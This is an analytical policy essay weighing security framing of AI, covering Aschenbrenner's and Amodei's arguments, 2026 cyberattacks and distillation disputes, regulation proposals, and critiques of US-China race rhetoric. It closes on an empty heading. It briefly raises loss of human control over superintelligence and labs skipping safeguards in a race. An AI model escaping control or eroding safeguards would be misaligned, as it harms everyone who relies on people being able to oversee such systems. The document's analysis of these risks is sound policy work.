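Leopold Aschenbrenner made the boldest version of the military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His main illustration of the advantage superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could give is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition of roughly equal size destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to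 a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He argues that billions of automated researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be worth as much as the coalition's lead of decades.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both doubt that nuclear weapons would protect a country that fell behind in AI, because AI might, for example, locate hidden submarines. Amodei accepts that deterrence could still work but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

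They also fear what a dictator could do at home. Dictators need soldiers and police officers to carry out their orders, and some refuse. AI could remove that limit by watching everyone and obeying every command. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI to repress the Uyghurs. Aschenbrenner wants free societies to lead because they can correct their mistakes, and he fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall. He says his case does not depend on American values being better.

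These are forecasts, and each depends on several things happening in turn. Bauschard asks which capabilities the leading country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. The Gulf War doesn't resolve these questions, because the coalition won with weapons and trained soldiers it already had, while a laboratory with a better model would still have to turn its ideas into working weapons. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do much of the building, though he concedes that frictions could slow things down.

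Fear of catastrophic misuse is a separate part of the case and does not depend on China. Amodei reported that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models were perhaps doubling or tripling a person's likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. He considers the best objection to be that people who would want such a weapon may lack the patience for months of work or may fear infecting themselves. He answers that even if the motive is very rare, it only has to lead to one attack. That is a sound reason to take precautions, but it does not establish how much attention a rare disaster deserves compared with harms that happen every day.

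### What the events of 2026 support

When Aschenbrenner wrote, the cyber part of the argument was largely prediction. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, and withheld the model from public release. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats this as evidence that the risks of misuse are no longer hypothetical. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei went further and called it proof that AI models now matter to nations' strategic position.

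A wave of AI-assisted attacks followed. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such hacking since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (December 2026).

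These warnings confirm that AI helps attackers, but they are little evidence of the value of having the best model. Many of the attackers in the British report used cheap models that anyone can download. The agency found their methods faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. A minister acting on this advice would fund software updates in hospitals and councils, which has little to do with beating China. Where the attackers are ordinary criminals, their attacks are also the kind of sub-existential misuse that critics say security framing neglects, and here a security agency drew attention to it.

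The year's main evidence about China concerned distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Distillation is indeed common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. An unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese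 developers called it one factor among several.

If the accusation is right, Chinese companies have found a cheap way to acquire some of American models' capabilities, and the United States has a reason to treat access to its models as a security matter. But the episode also casts doubt on the idea of a decisive lead. Mahmood (2026) estimates in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take an average of three months to catch up with the frontier. If rivals can catch up that quickly, neither country could long hold the lead of a year or more that Aschenbrenner describes in his comparison with the Gulf War.

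Aschenbrenner and Amodei both answer that each generation of AI may help to build the next. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could close it. The argument about coercion depends heavily on this feedback, and neither the autumn's cyberattacks nor the dispute over distillation is evidence for or against it.

The evidence that governments act fastest on security is mixed. Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI was a grave threat to national security because it would help many more people carry out large biological attacks. In January 2026 he still complained that some American policymakers denied that AI posed any risks. By June he found them more open to action, which he attributed to clear evidence of the risks, above all Mythos, as well as the promise of economic gains and a public backlash. Judging by his account, a demonstration seems to have moved officials more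 than three years of warnings.

DNA synthesis is a harder case for the claim. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order fulfilled a request containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no federal rule required such companies to screen their orders. This is among the most obvious security risks, and screening is a known partial remedy.

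### Lighter rules or stricter ones

People who agree that AI is a security matter disagree about what the government should demand of American companies. Those who want lighter rules argue that the greatest danger is losing the lead, and that American rules slow only American companies. Eric Schmidt, who preferred that the industry regulate itself, said China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the United Nations in September 2025 that overregulation concentrates power and so makes tyranny more likely.

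*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), another CNAS report, takes this worry seriously. It points out that Europe's share of notable AI models fell from just under a fifth in 2021 to 5.2 per cent in 2024, and partly blames European regulation. The figures are weak evidence against the European Union's AI Act in particular, because the Act came into force only in August 2024. The report also says that regulation alone does not determine competitiveness.

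Their own position is between light and strict rules. They call AI risk "a public problem in private hands" because companies understand the models, the government understands nuclear, biological and cyber threats, and neither can judge the danger alone. They also doubt that companies will keep voluntary promises as safeguards become more expensive. Google promised in 2024 to report on what its models could do, but after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro it took three weeks to publish a brief document and more than a month to publish a fuller evaluation.

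Egan and colleagues propose giving more money and authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, and protecting whistleblowers by law. They also want officials to plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary testing fails. They cite the history of nuclear power to persuade readers who dislike regulation. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but after that accident and the Chernobyl disaster, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. Egan and colleagues fear that rules written after an AI disaster would likewise be worse than rules prepared beforehand.

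Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute (a think tank founded by veterans of President Trump's first administration), rejects the "safetyism" and "doomerism" of earlier policy and wants less regulation of data centres and energy. But Mahmood also writes that releases of new models "are now national security events", and asks for independent government testing, tighter export controls and better protection of laboratories against theft. The strategy would also require foreign adversaries to prove by technical means that they were not using AI to threaten American lives. It does not specify whether American companies would have to submit their models for testing.

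A 2026 paper from the think tank CNAS argues that businesses and governments may pay for safer AI because they tend to avoid risk. Consumers, however, often cannot judge how safe a product is, and some of the harm from its misuse falls on people who never bought it. CNAS therefore recommends requiring companies to tell the government about certain severe risks, including those from models they use only internally. It also recommends that Congress settle in advance who is liable when AI causes harm. Liability law is an ordinary remedy for injured customers, but CNAS recommends it here for reasons of national security.

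Amodei's proposal is the strictest of these. Until early 2026 he mainly asked for transparency, because he thought that rules written too early would miss the real risks. In June 2026 he concluded that the risks had arrived and proposed regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

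He argues that safeguards should be compulsory partly because any company can save money by removing its own. The filters that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping with biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of those models.

Amodei would limit the power to block a model to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. This would make the power harder to abuse, but a model that helped swindlers or gave harmful advice to teenagers could still pass every test. The same essay also addresses other concerns, proposing wage insurance for displaced workers and limits on domestic surveillance. Even so, a regulator built around security could be strong and have no authority over most of the harms that people meet in daily life.

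Amodei thanks Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, for comments on that essay, so the agreement between Anthropic and the think tank is not entirely independent.

### The security case against the large companies

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, accept that the United States should stay at the forefront of AI, but do not think it should rely on its largest technology companies to do so. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), they propose that the government own and run some data centres and models. They also want rules for private companies like those for railways and other utilities. A company that sold computing power, for example, might have to serve all customers on equal terms and not build models itself.

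Dependence on private suppliers is central to their argument. Elon Musk acknowledged withholding his company's satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack, and they ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy in a war. A government that relied on a single AI supplier would face the same problem and have little choice about the price. Companies' profits can also conflict with the national interest. Many of the companies that invoke China do business there, depend on factories there or have tried to enter its market.

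Mark Zuckerberg argued that breaking up the American technology giants would leave Chinese ones to dominate. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that companies with little competition and no regulation tend to stop innovating and to block others from doing so. Bell Labs, which defenders of large companies often cite, was the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, but the government regulated AT&T closely, and its regulated profits paid for the research.

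They also count rights and democracy as part of security, arguing that AI could cause strife at home and weaken American influence abroad if it disregards them. Security framing can evidently include domestic harms, but here it does so by defining "security" so broadly that the word covers most of what a good government does anyway and no longer helps anyone decide what to do first.

The plan's weak point is funding. The largest existing public programme that Sitaraman and Pascal discuss had a budget request of $455 million. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* reports that four technology companies expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, about 700 times as much. Sitaraman and Pascal say public AI would complement private investment and serve needs that companies neglect, which is a more modest aim than independence from those companies. They also acknowledge that the government has spied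 on civil-rights leaders and collected Americans' data in bulk, and they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Without these safeguards, a public system could make such abuses easier.

### A real threat and the best way to handle it

The main objection to the argument is that, although the threat is real, a security frame is not the best way to handle it. AI can accurately be described as a possible weapon, but also as a consumer product and a tool that employers use. Entman argued that a true description can still steer people by what it leaves out. Wæver argued that the word "security" brings with it a habit of looking for an enemy and a claim to special powers.

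Critics add that describing AI as a national security matter may help create the danger. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses securitization theory to argue that Aschenbrenner's account makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* similarly complains that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to defend itself can look like aggression to another, which then arms in response.

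Aschenbrenner replies that the rivalry will come whatever Americans call it. He expects China's leaders to see the stakes for themselves once AI companies are worth trillions of dollars and machines are doing the work of software engineers. He thinks a treaty would be unstable because each side would fear that the other was about to break out of it and reach superintelligence first. He therefore sees a comfortable lead as the best hope for both safety and victory. The United States could pause for six months at a critical point to make sure its systems were safe if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months. He adds that American leadership made nuclear nonproliferation agreements possible.

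Amodei's reply relies less on rivalry. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". He also asks for a civilian regulator with limited powers, which is very different from the emergency measures that worry securitization scholars.

His answer is convincing for catastrophic misuse, because a law on testing does not require anyone to treat China as an enemy, but the race is a harder case. CNAS, which supports keeping the American lead, admits that pursuing it may push aside concerns about misuse and loss of control. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead provides extra time also works only if someone eventually agrees to use that time. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 to use part of the lead to slow down, Leavy (2026) objected in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan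 is a gift to China* that this would help China, an objection that could be made however large the lead becomes.

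## The case that talk of a race misreads China and shields the industry

Critics of race framing often argue both that it is inaccurate and that it serves AI companies. They call it inaccurate either because China is not trying to beat the United States to AGI or because nobody could win such a race. They say companies use it to resist regulation and to ask for public money. Either claim could be true without the other. American companies could exploit the race to escape a privacy law even if China were racing as hard as it can, and an executive who wrongly warned of a race could be sincere and gain nothing by it.

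### Whether China is racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on the risks of AI, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of a race gets China wrong. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that talk of a race, like a race itself, could do damage by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety and by raising the risk of conflict. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

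In 2025 he criticized a narrower claim, that China is racing to reach superintelligence and intends to turn victory into lasting dominance. He concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a judgement that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote with approval. His conclusion still allows for plenty of ordinary rivalry, since China can want to lead in AI, and its companies can compete with American ones for customers, without the Chinese state having organized itself to reach superintelligence first.

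The main evidence is in Chinese policy. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. It aims to spread AI through one industry after another, to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains a line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it does not commit the state to a particular approach. The line may also be less ambitious than it sounds in English, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

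The funding and organization of Chinese AI also suggest that China is not racing to build AGI. A state determined to build it first would probably gather its scarce advanced chips in a few places, and Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to do so. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks betting everything on AGI would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. She argues that spreading AI through the economy suits China better because the country has strong industry and plenty of sector-specific data.

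Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, believe that it must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, buying more chips for language models is not the way to achieve it. But the name of Zhu's institute suggests that AGI is not just an American goal.

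Rendall and colleagues also see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They doubt that Washington has consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened export controls and let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The statements and actions of Chinese companies are evidence against this case. The heads of several, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and their models closely follow American ones. They may not need a state plan to pursue it, since no federal strategy prompted OpenAI or Anthropic to do so. A Chinese state strategy that omits AGI is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese laboratories are attempting.

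Chinese leaders also use the language of rivalry. Abiri (2025) criticizes race arguments in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* but quotes President Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". A public plan would not reveal a secret programme, and Abiri cautions that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from published statements and rules because its deliberations are closed.

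Some of the evidence is also becoming dated. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that by September 2026 Xi had agreed to official talks with Washington about the risks and benefits of "super intelligence". The AI+ plan is therefore no longer a safe basis for inferring that China's leaders ignore the subject, although a government can take superintelligence seriously as a danger without hurrying to build it. The public record shows that Chinese companies are competing near the frontier and that the state wants the economic and military benefits of AI, but it does not yet show a state drive for superintelligence of the kind Aschenbrenner feared.

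### Whether anyone could win

A separate objection to the race framing applies even if both countries are competing hard. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a race needs a finish line. The Moon landing was the finish line of the space race, but military AI capabilities keep accumulating and spread to anyone with the means to build them. The only lasting way to win would be to use a temporary lead to disable the rival permanently, by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research, or by threatening annihilation. If policymakers intend that, Arbel and Tokson write, they should say so and let the public debate it.

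Critics of the race framing also think that when one side speeds up, it can help its rival advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about how it worked. Every competitor could still see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, enormous investment and unwritten know-how, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and researchers changing jobs. AI that improves itself is a harder exception, and their answer to it is the least secure part of their case. They argue that a lasting advantage would require exponential returns, and that diminishing returns are normal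 in technology. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, think that coding agents may already have begun a cycle of self-improvement, and they take seriously the possibility that it would give one state a decisive advantage.

### What the industry gains

In about 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, argued that talk of a race with China serves the industry's interests. It traced how the race had grown from an occasional talking point into a position backed by organizations. In October 2021, the month the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence closed, its leaders founded the privately financed Special Competitive Studies Project, with the same stated goals and Eric Schmidt again as chair. The new body called technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore", and a company that officials see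 this way is harder to break up.

AI Now found the race argument being used in three areas of policy. The best documented is competition law. In 2021 an industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a white paper arguing that several antitrust bills then before the House posed national security problems. It said, among other things, that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals, and that forcing companies to share data could expose that data to foreigners. Twelve former security officials later signed a similarly worded letter. *Politico* then found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

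A vice-president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in 2022 that a proposed federal privacy law could hold American companies back in a global race with China. Such arguments usually assume that Chinese companies can do as they like with personal data. AI Now pointed to China's growing body of data-protection law and to Chinese residents' objections to facial recognition, without claiming that the laws were adequate or well enforced. The claims that race talk misreads China and that it shields the industry support each other here, because the argument against the privacy law depends on a mistaken picture of China.

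The last area is public spending. Schmidt's commission had itself warned that the concentration of the AI industry threatened American competitiveness. One response was a plan for a national pool of computing power and data for researchers, which supporters presented as a way to democratize AI. AI Now objected that the government would in practice rent the computers from the same few companies. The plan could therefore send public money to the companies whose dominance had prompted it.

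These examples show that companies and their allies used the argument, but not that it worked. AI Now itself reports a prominent case in which it failed. President Biden, in his July 2021 order on competition, rejected tolerating domestic monopolies as the answer to foreign ones. China, meanwhile, was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, which made it awkward to argue that only American companies faced such scrutiny.

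In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge extend the suspicion from talk of China to talk of safety. They argue that practices companies present as protective, such as testing models and publishing content moderation rules, can also steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. In the case of catastrophic misuse, a company that publishes careful tests of whether its models help with biological weapons may persuade officials that nobody else needs to test them. OpenAI's 2025 request for relief from state laws in exchange for cooperating voluntarily with the federal government fits their argument about voluntary standards. But compulsory regulation would also need tests, so the same work can support either approach.

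The companies could profit from fear of China and still be right about it. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the race story sincerely believe it. A critic's affiliation doesn't refute their argument either. Abiri, who wants stricter rules, teaches law at Peking University, but that doesn't settle how long an American lead would last.

A speaker's stake in a claim matters most when outsiders cannot check it. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology companies' lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. In 2017 Altman told intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", a claim outsiders could not check. But anyone can test the claim that Chinese models are close behind American ones, because many of those models can be downloaded. It is therefore reasonable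 to discount what executives say about Beijing's secret intentions much more heavily than what they say about the quality of DeepSeek's latest release.

### Three assumptions behind the case for fewer rules

In his article, Abiri takes national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He opposes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the view that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so states should win first and regulate later. He argues that this makes sense only if three assumptions hold: a lead gained by speed lasts, rules slow innovation enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

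Few people defend the view in this pure form. In May 2025 Altman asked a Senate committee for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which allows for some rules. The three assumptions still help in analysing the argument, since anyone who wants lighter rules for the sake of the race relies on each of them to some degree.

Abiri's main evidence against the assumption that a lead lasts is how quickly Chinese models caught up. He cites Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The American lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. During 2024 it also fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The lead shrank even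 though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

He attributes the convergence to leaks, open publication, the movement of researchers and, above all, falling costs. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Followers can therefore soon afford a level of performance that only the leader could afford before.

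The figure of 1.7 per cent makes the gap look smaller than it was. Chatbot Arena rates models much as chess federations rate players, on a scale with no natural zero, so a percentage of a rating means little. The ratings show that voters only slightly preferred the American model's answers, but they do not measure whether the Chinese model could do the same work in a laboratory or a cyberattack. On a test such as MMLU, the gap also closes when the best models approach full marks, whatever their other abilities.

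Estimates from 2026 support Abiri's general point but not the impression that the gap had almost gone. Mahmood's three-month estimate cannot be compared directly with the 1.7 per cent figure, because it measures time and covers all open-weight models, not only Chinese ones. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as doggedly pursuing the American models, sometimes a bit closer and sometimes a bit further behind. In late 2026 they were still some months behind. A lead of months is short by the standards of military technology, but models are improving so fast that it can still mean a considerable difference in capability.

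This part of Abiri's case is weakest on hardware. A country can lose its lead in models but keep its lead in chips, and having more chips lets it train more models and run more copies of them. Chris McGuire, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, argues that a country's total computing power is what counts, and that this depends on both the number and the quality of the chips it can make. Abiri cites DeepSeek's success with restricted chips as a sign that clever methods can overcome export controls. But in a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

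Abiri disputes the claim that rules slow innovation, using evidence mostly from other industries. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022, while the number of approvals rose. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" in which companies could test new products under supervision, and participants raised 15 per cent more funding. California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles helped create the market in which Tesla grew.

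These cases show that good regulation can be quicker than bad regulation, but not that it is quicker than no regulation. The drug agency got faster after Congress let it charge companies fees and commit to deadlines, so the comparison is between a well-funded review and a poorly funded one. Abiri presents a survey of investors as early evidence about AI, but the survey is about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies. He acknowledges that America's banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks the most.

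China is the most relevant case, and Abiri treats it inconsistently. To rebut the idea that Chinese developers work without constraint, he cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators assessed it. A few pages later, he argues that oversight need not delay anyone, since most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. Both may be true of different times, because the procedure became more standardized. But a six-month delay is longer than many estimates of the United States' lead, so someone who values that lead could fairly cite Baidu against him.

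Abiri's history of the Chinese rules is more persuasive. The 2023 draft would have required every generative AI service to get a licence before launching. The final version dropped that rule and a requirement that all model output be accurate, but kept the security assessments, the filing of algorithms and the duty to respect "core socialist values". Beijing loosened its rules partly to help its companies compete, and still had binding requirements that the United States lacked. Abiri concludes that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does. His examples support that conclusion, but not a much stronger one.

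Abiri disputes the assumption that speed brings net security, using three periods that Amodei described to the Senate in 2023. In the near term, he is mainly concerned with false images and propaganda. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent share prices down. Scholars most often propose labels that record where a file came from, disclosure of how platforms select what people see, and liability for foreseeable harm. All three need law behind them, so a government that gives up regulation for speed also gives up these defences. The same is true in the medium term of auditing models before release and screening DNA orders. In the long term, he expects a race to AGI to weaken the incentive to keep such systems under control.

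The argument is a strong reply to the idea that safeguards are only a burden. However, American rules bind American companies, and a Russian intelligence unit with its own model would not add labels. Abiri cites an OpenAI tool that recognized over 95 per cent of images even after ordinary edits, but those images came from OpenAI's own generator.

This problem is worse if he is right about how knowledge leaks. If capabilities reach every rival within months, a rule that makes one American laboratory careful also protects the public for only a few months, unless other countries adopt it. This strengthens the case for international rules on developers over purely national ones, and for defences that work no matter who built the model. A company that screens its DNA orders will stop a dangerous request whether the customer had help from an American model, a Chinese one or none.

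### How a belief can start a race

Many critics care less about whether the race is real than about whether talking about it could make it real. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from Cambridge University whose contributors argue that the framing is powerful because it can fulfil itself. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires.

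When American officials come to believe that China is racing, they raise spending, restrict exports and remove safeguards. Chinese officials cannot tell whether the aim is defence or domination, so they speed up to be safe. American officials then take that investment as proof that they were right. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar "snowball effect" already under way, in which American controls and Chinese responses lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

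Talk of a race can cause one only if each side would hold back when it trusted the other to do the same. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2 and being the only one to hold back at 0. Racing alone scores lower than mutual restraint because the government could lose control of a hastily built system. If the government puts the chance that its rival will race at *p*, restraint is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so restraint is better when *p* is below one third. A campaign that raised officials' estimate of *p* from 20 to 40 per cent would therefore lead the government to race, even if nothing in the rival country had changed.

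Suppose the government thinks that a lead would be decisive, and values racing alone at 5. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, and reassuring talk achieves nothing. People who reply that China would race anyway hold this position. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies their argument as the usual defence of racing. So the dispute over whether leads last also bears on whether words matter. People who expect a decisive lead have little reason to worry about provoking a rival they assume wants it just as much.

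Rendall and colleagues think the United States and China should both prefer restraint, because racing carries three dangers. The United States could lose. The race could lead to war, for instance if one side feared that the other's AI was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons, or if governments let machines decide whether to launch them. Or people could lose control of superintelligence, and then it would hardly matter which country had built it.

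That last danger is the clearest example of a risk that race framing obscures. It threatens every state, but a race gives each one reasons to neglect it. A race leaves less time for research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, gives laboratories a motive to keep their methods secret, and makes working with the other side look like helping it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, and called this "global Russian roulette". Wang was himself a leading promoter of the race, and had bought the advertisement about winning the "AI War" that January.

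Rendall and colleagues also point out that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think governments could likewise share methods for controlling AI, even without a treaty.

The evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese behaviour is thin, and the best of it is an anecdote. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If that experience was common, race framing drew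 attention away from shared dangers in Beijing as well as in Washington.

The effects of race rhetoric are also difficult to separate from those of US policy. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, which gave Beijing a strong reason to build its own industry regardless of how Americans described the competition. Xi had been urging mastery of core AI technologies since 2018. A critic who blames rhetoric for the escalation would need to show that softer language with the same export controls would have produced a milder response.

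### The talks of autumn 2026

If talk of a race makes cooperation with China impossible, 2026 should have been a bad year for cooperation. In the spring, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel with two Chinese scientists on international regulation of AI. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Rendall and colleagues note that in September Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

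That same month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in the spring that the two governments were considering official discussions, with Bessent leading the American side.

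The agreement refutes the strongest version of the critics' claim. Officials who talked of winning could negotiate with their rival at the same time, and one of them was in line to lead the talks. Race framing may even have helped, since a government that has spent years describing AI as decisive for national power is unlikely to think it too minor for a summit. The term "super intelligence" suggests the two leaders were discussing the most powerful systems, not just trade in chips.

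An incident channel is weaker evidence against Abiri's version of the argument, that rivalry reduces cooperation to promises that bind nobody. He observed that the 2023 declaration from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, contained only one firm commitment, to meet again. An incident channel is more practical than that. It could stop one country from mistaking a runaway system for an attack, one of the dangers Rendall and colleagues describe. But it doesn't limit how fast companies build or the risks they take.

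Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (19 November 2026) showed how far apart the two leaders remained on binding rules. Trump's refusal fits the view that race framing hinders agreement on common limits, but he also opposed strict AI rules at home and might have refused global ones even without a rival. Xi's appeal doesn't prove restraint either, because the country that is behind has the most to gain from a rule that slows the leader.

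## The argument that security concerns crowd out other harms, and the reply

Many critics of security framing say that while officials attend to weapons, hackers and rival states, they neglect the people whom AI is already harming. This complaint would stand even if every warning were true, so these critics do not have to show that China is harmless or that executives are insincere.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, is one of the best-known proponents of this view. In the institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, she objected that a Republican plan would stop states from regulating AI when its harms were "no longer theoretical", and cited the chatbots that children use, harms to workers, and flaws in privacy and security. Her colleague Kate Brennan saw an imbalance in the 253-page report that a bipartisan House task force published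 in December 2024. She credited it with describing bias, discrimination and the displacement of workers, but complained that it focused mainly on national security and made few meaningful recommendations about these other harms.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, objected when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Michael Birtwistle, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had removed bias from the agency's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He warned that a narrower approach could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

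Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, make the argument on human rights grounds. Writing in September, after warnings from the heads of AI companies had dominated the news for two weeks, they asked what AI was doing to people and their rights in the meantime. Their main target is talk of runaway systems and extinction, which is broader than security framing. Kak and Brennan also object to several things, including the industry's lobbying and the government's enthusiasm for AI. Evidence that officials neglect discrimination would therefore not by itself show that security framing is the cause.

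### How crowding out could happen

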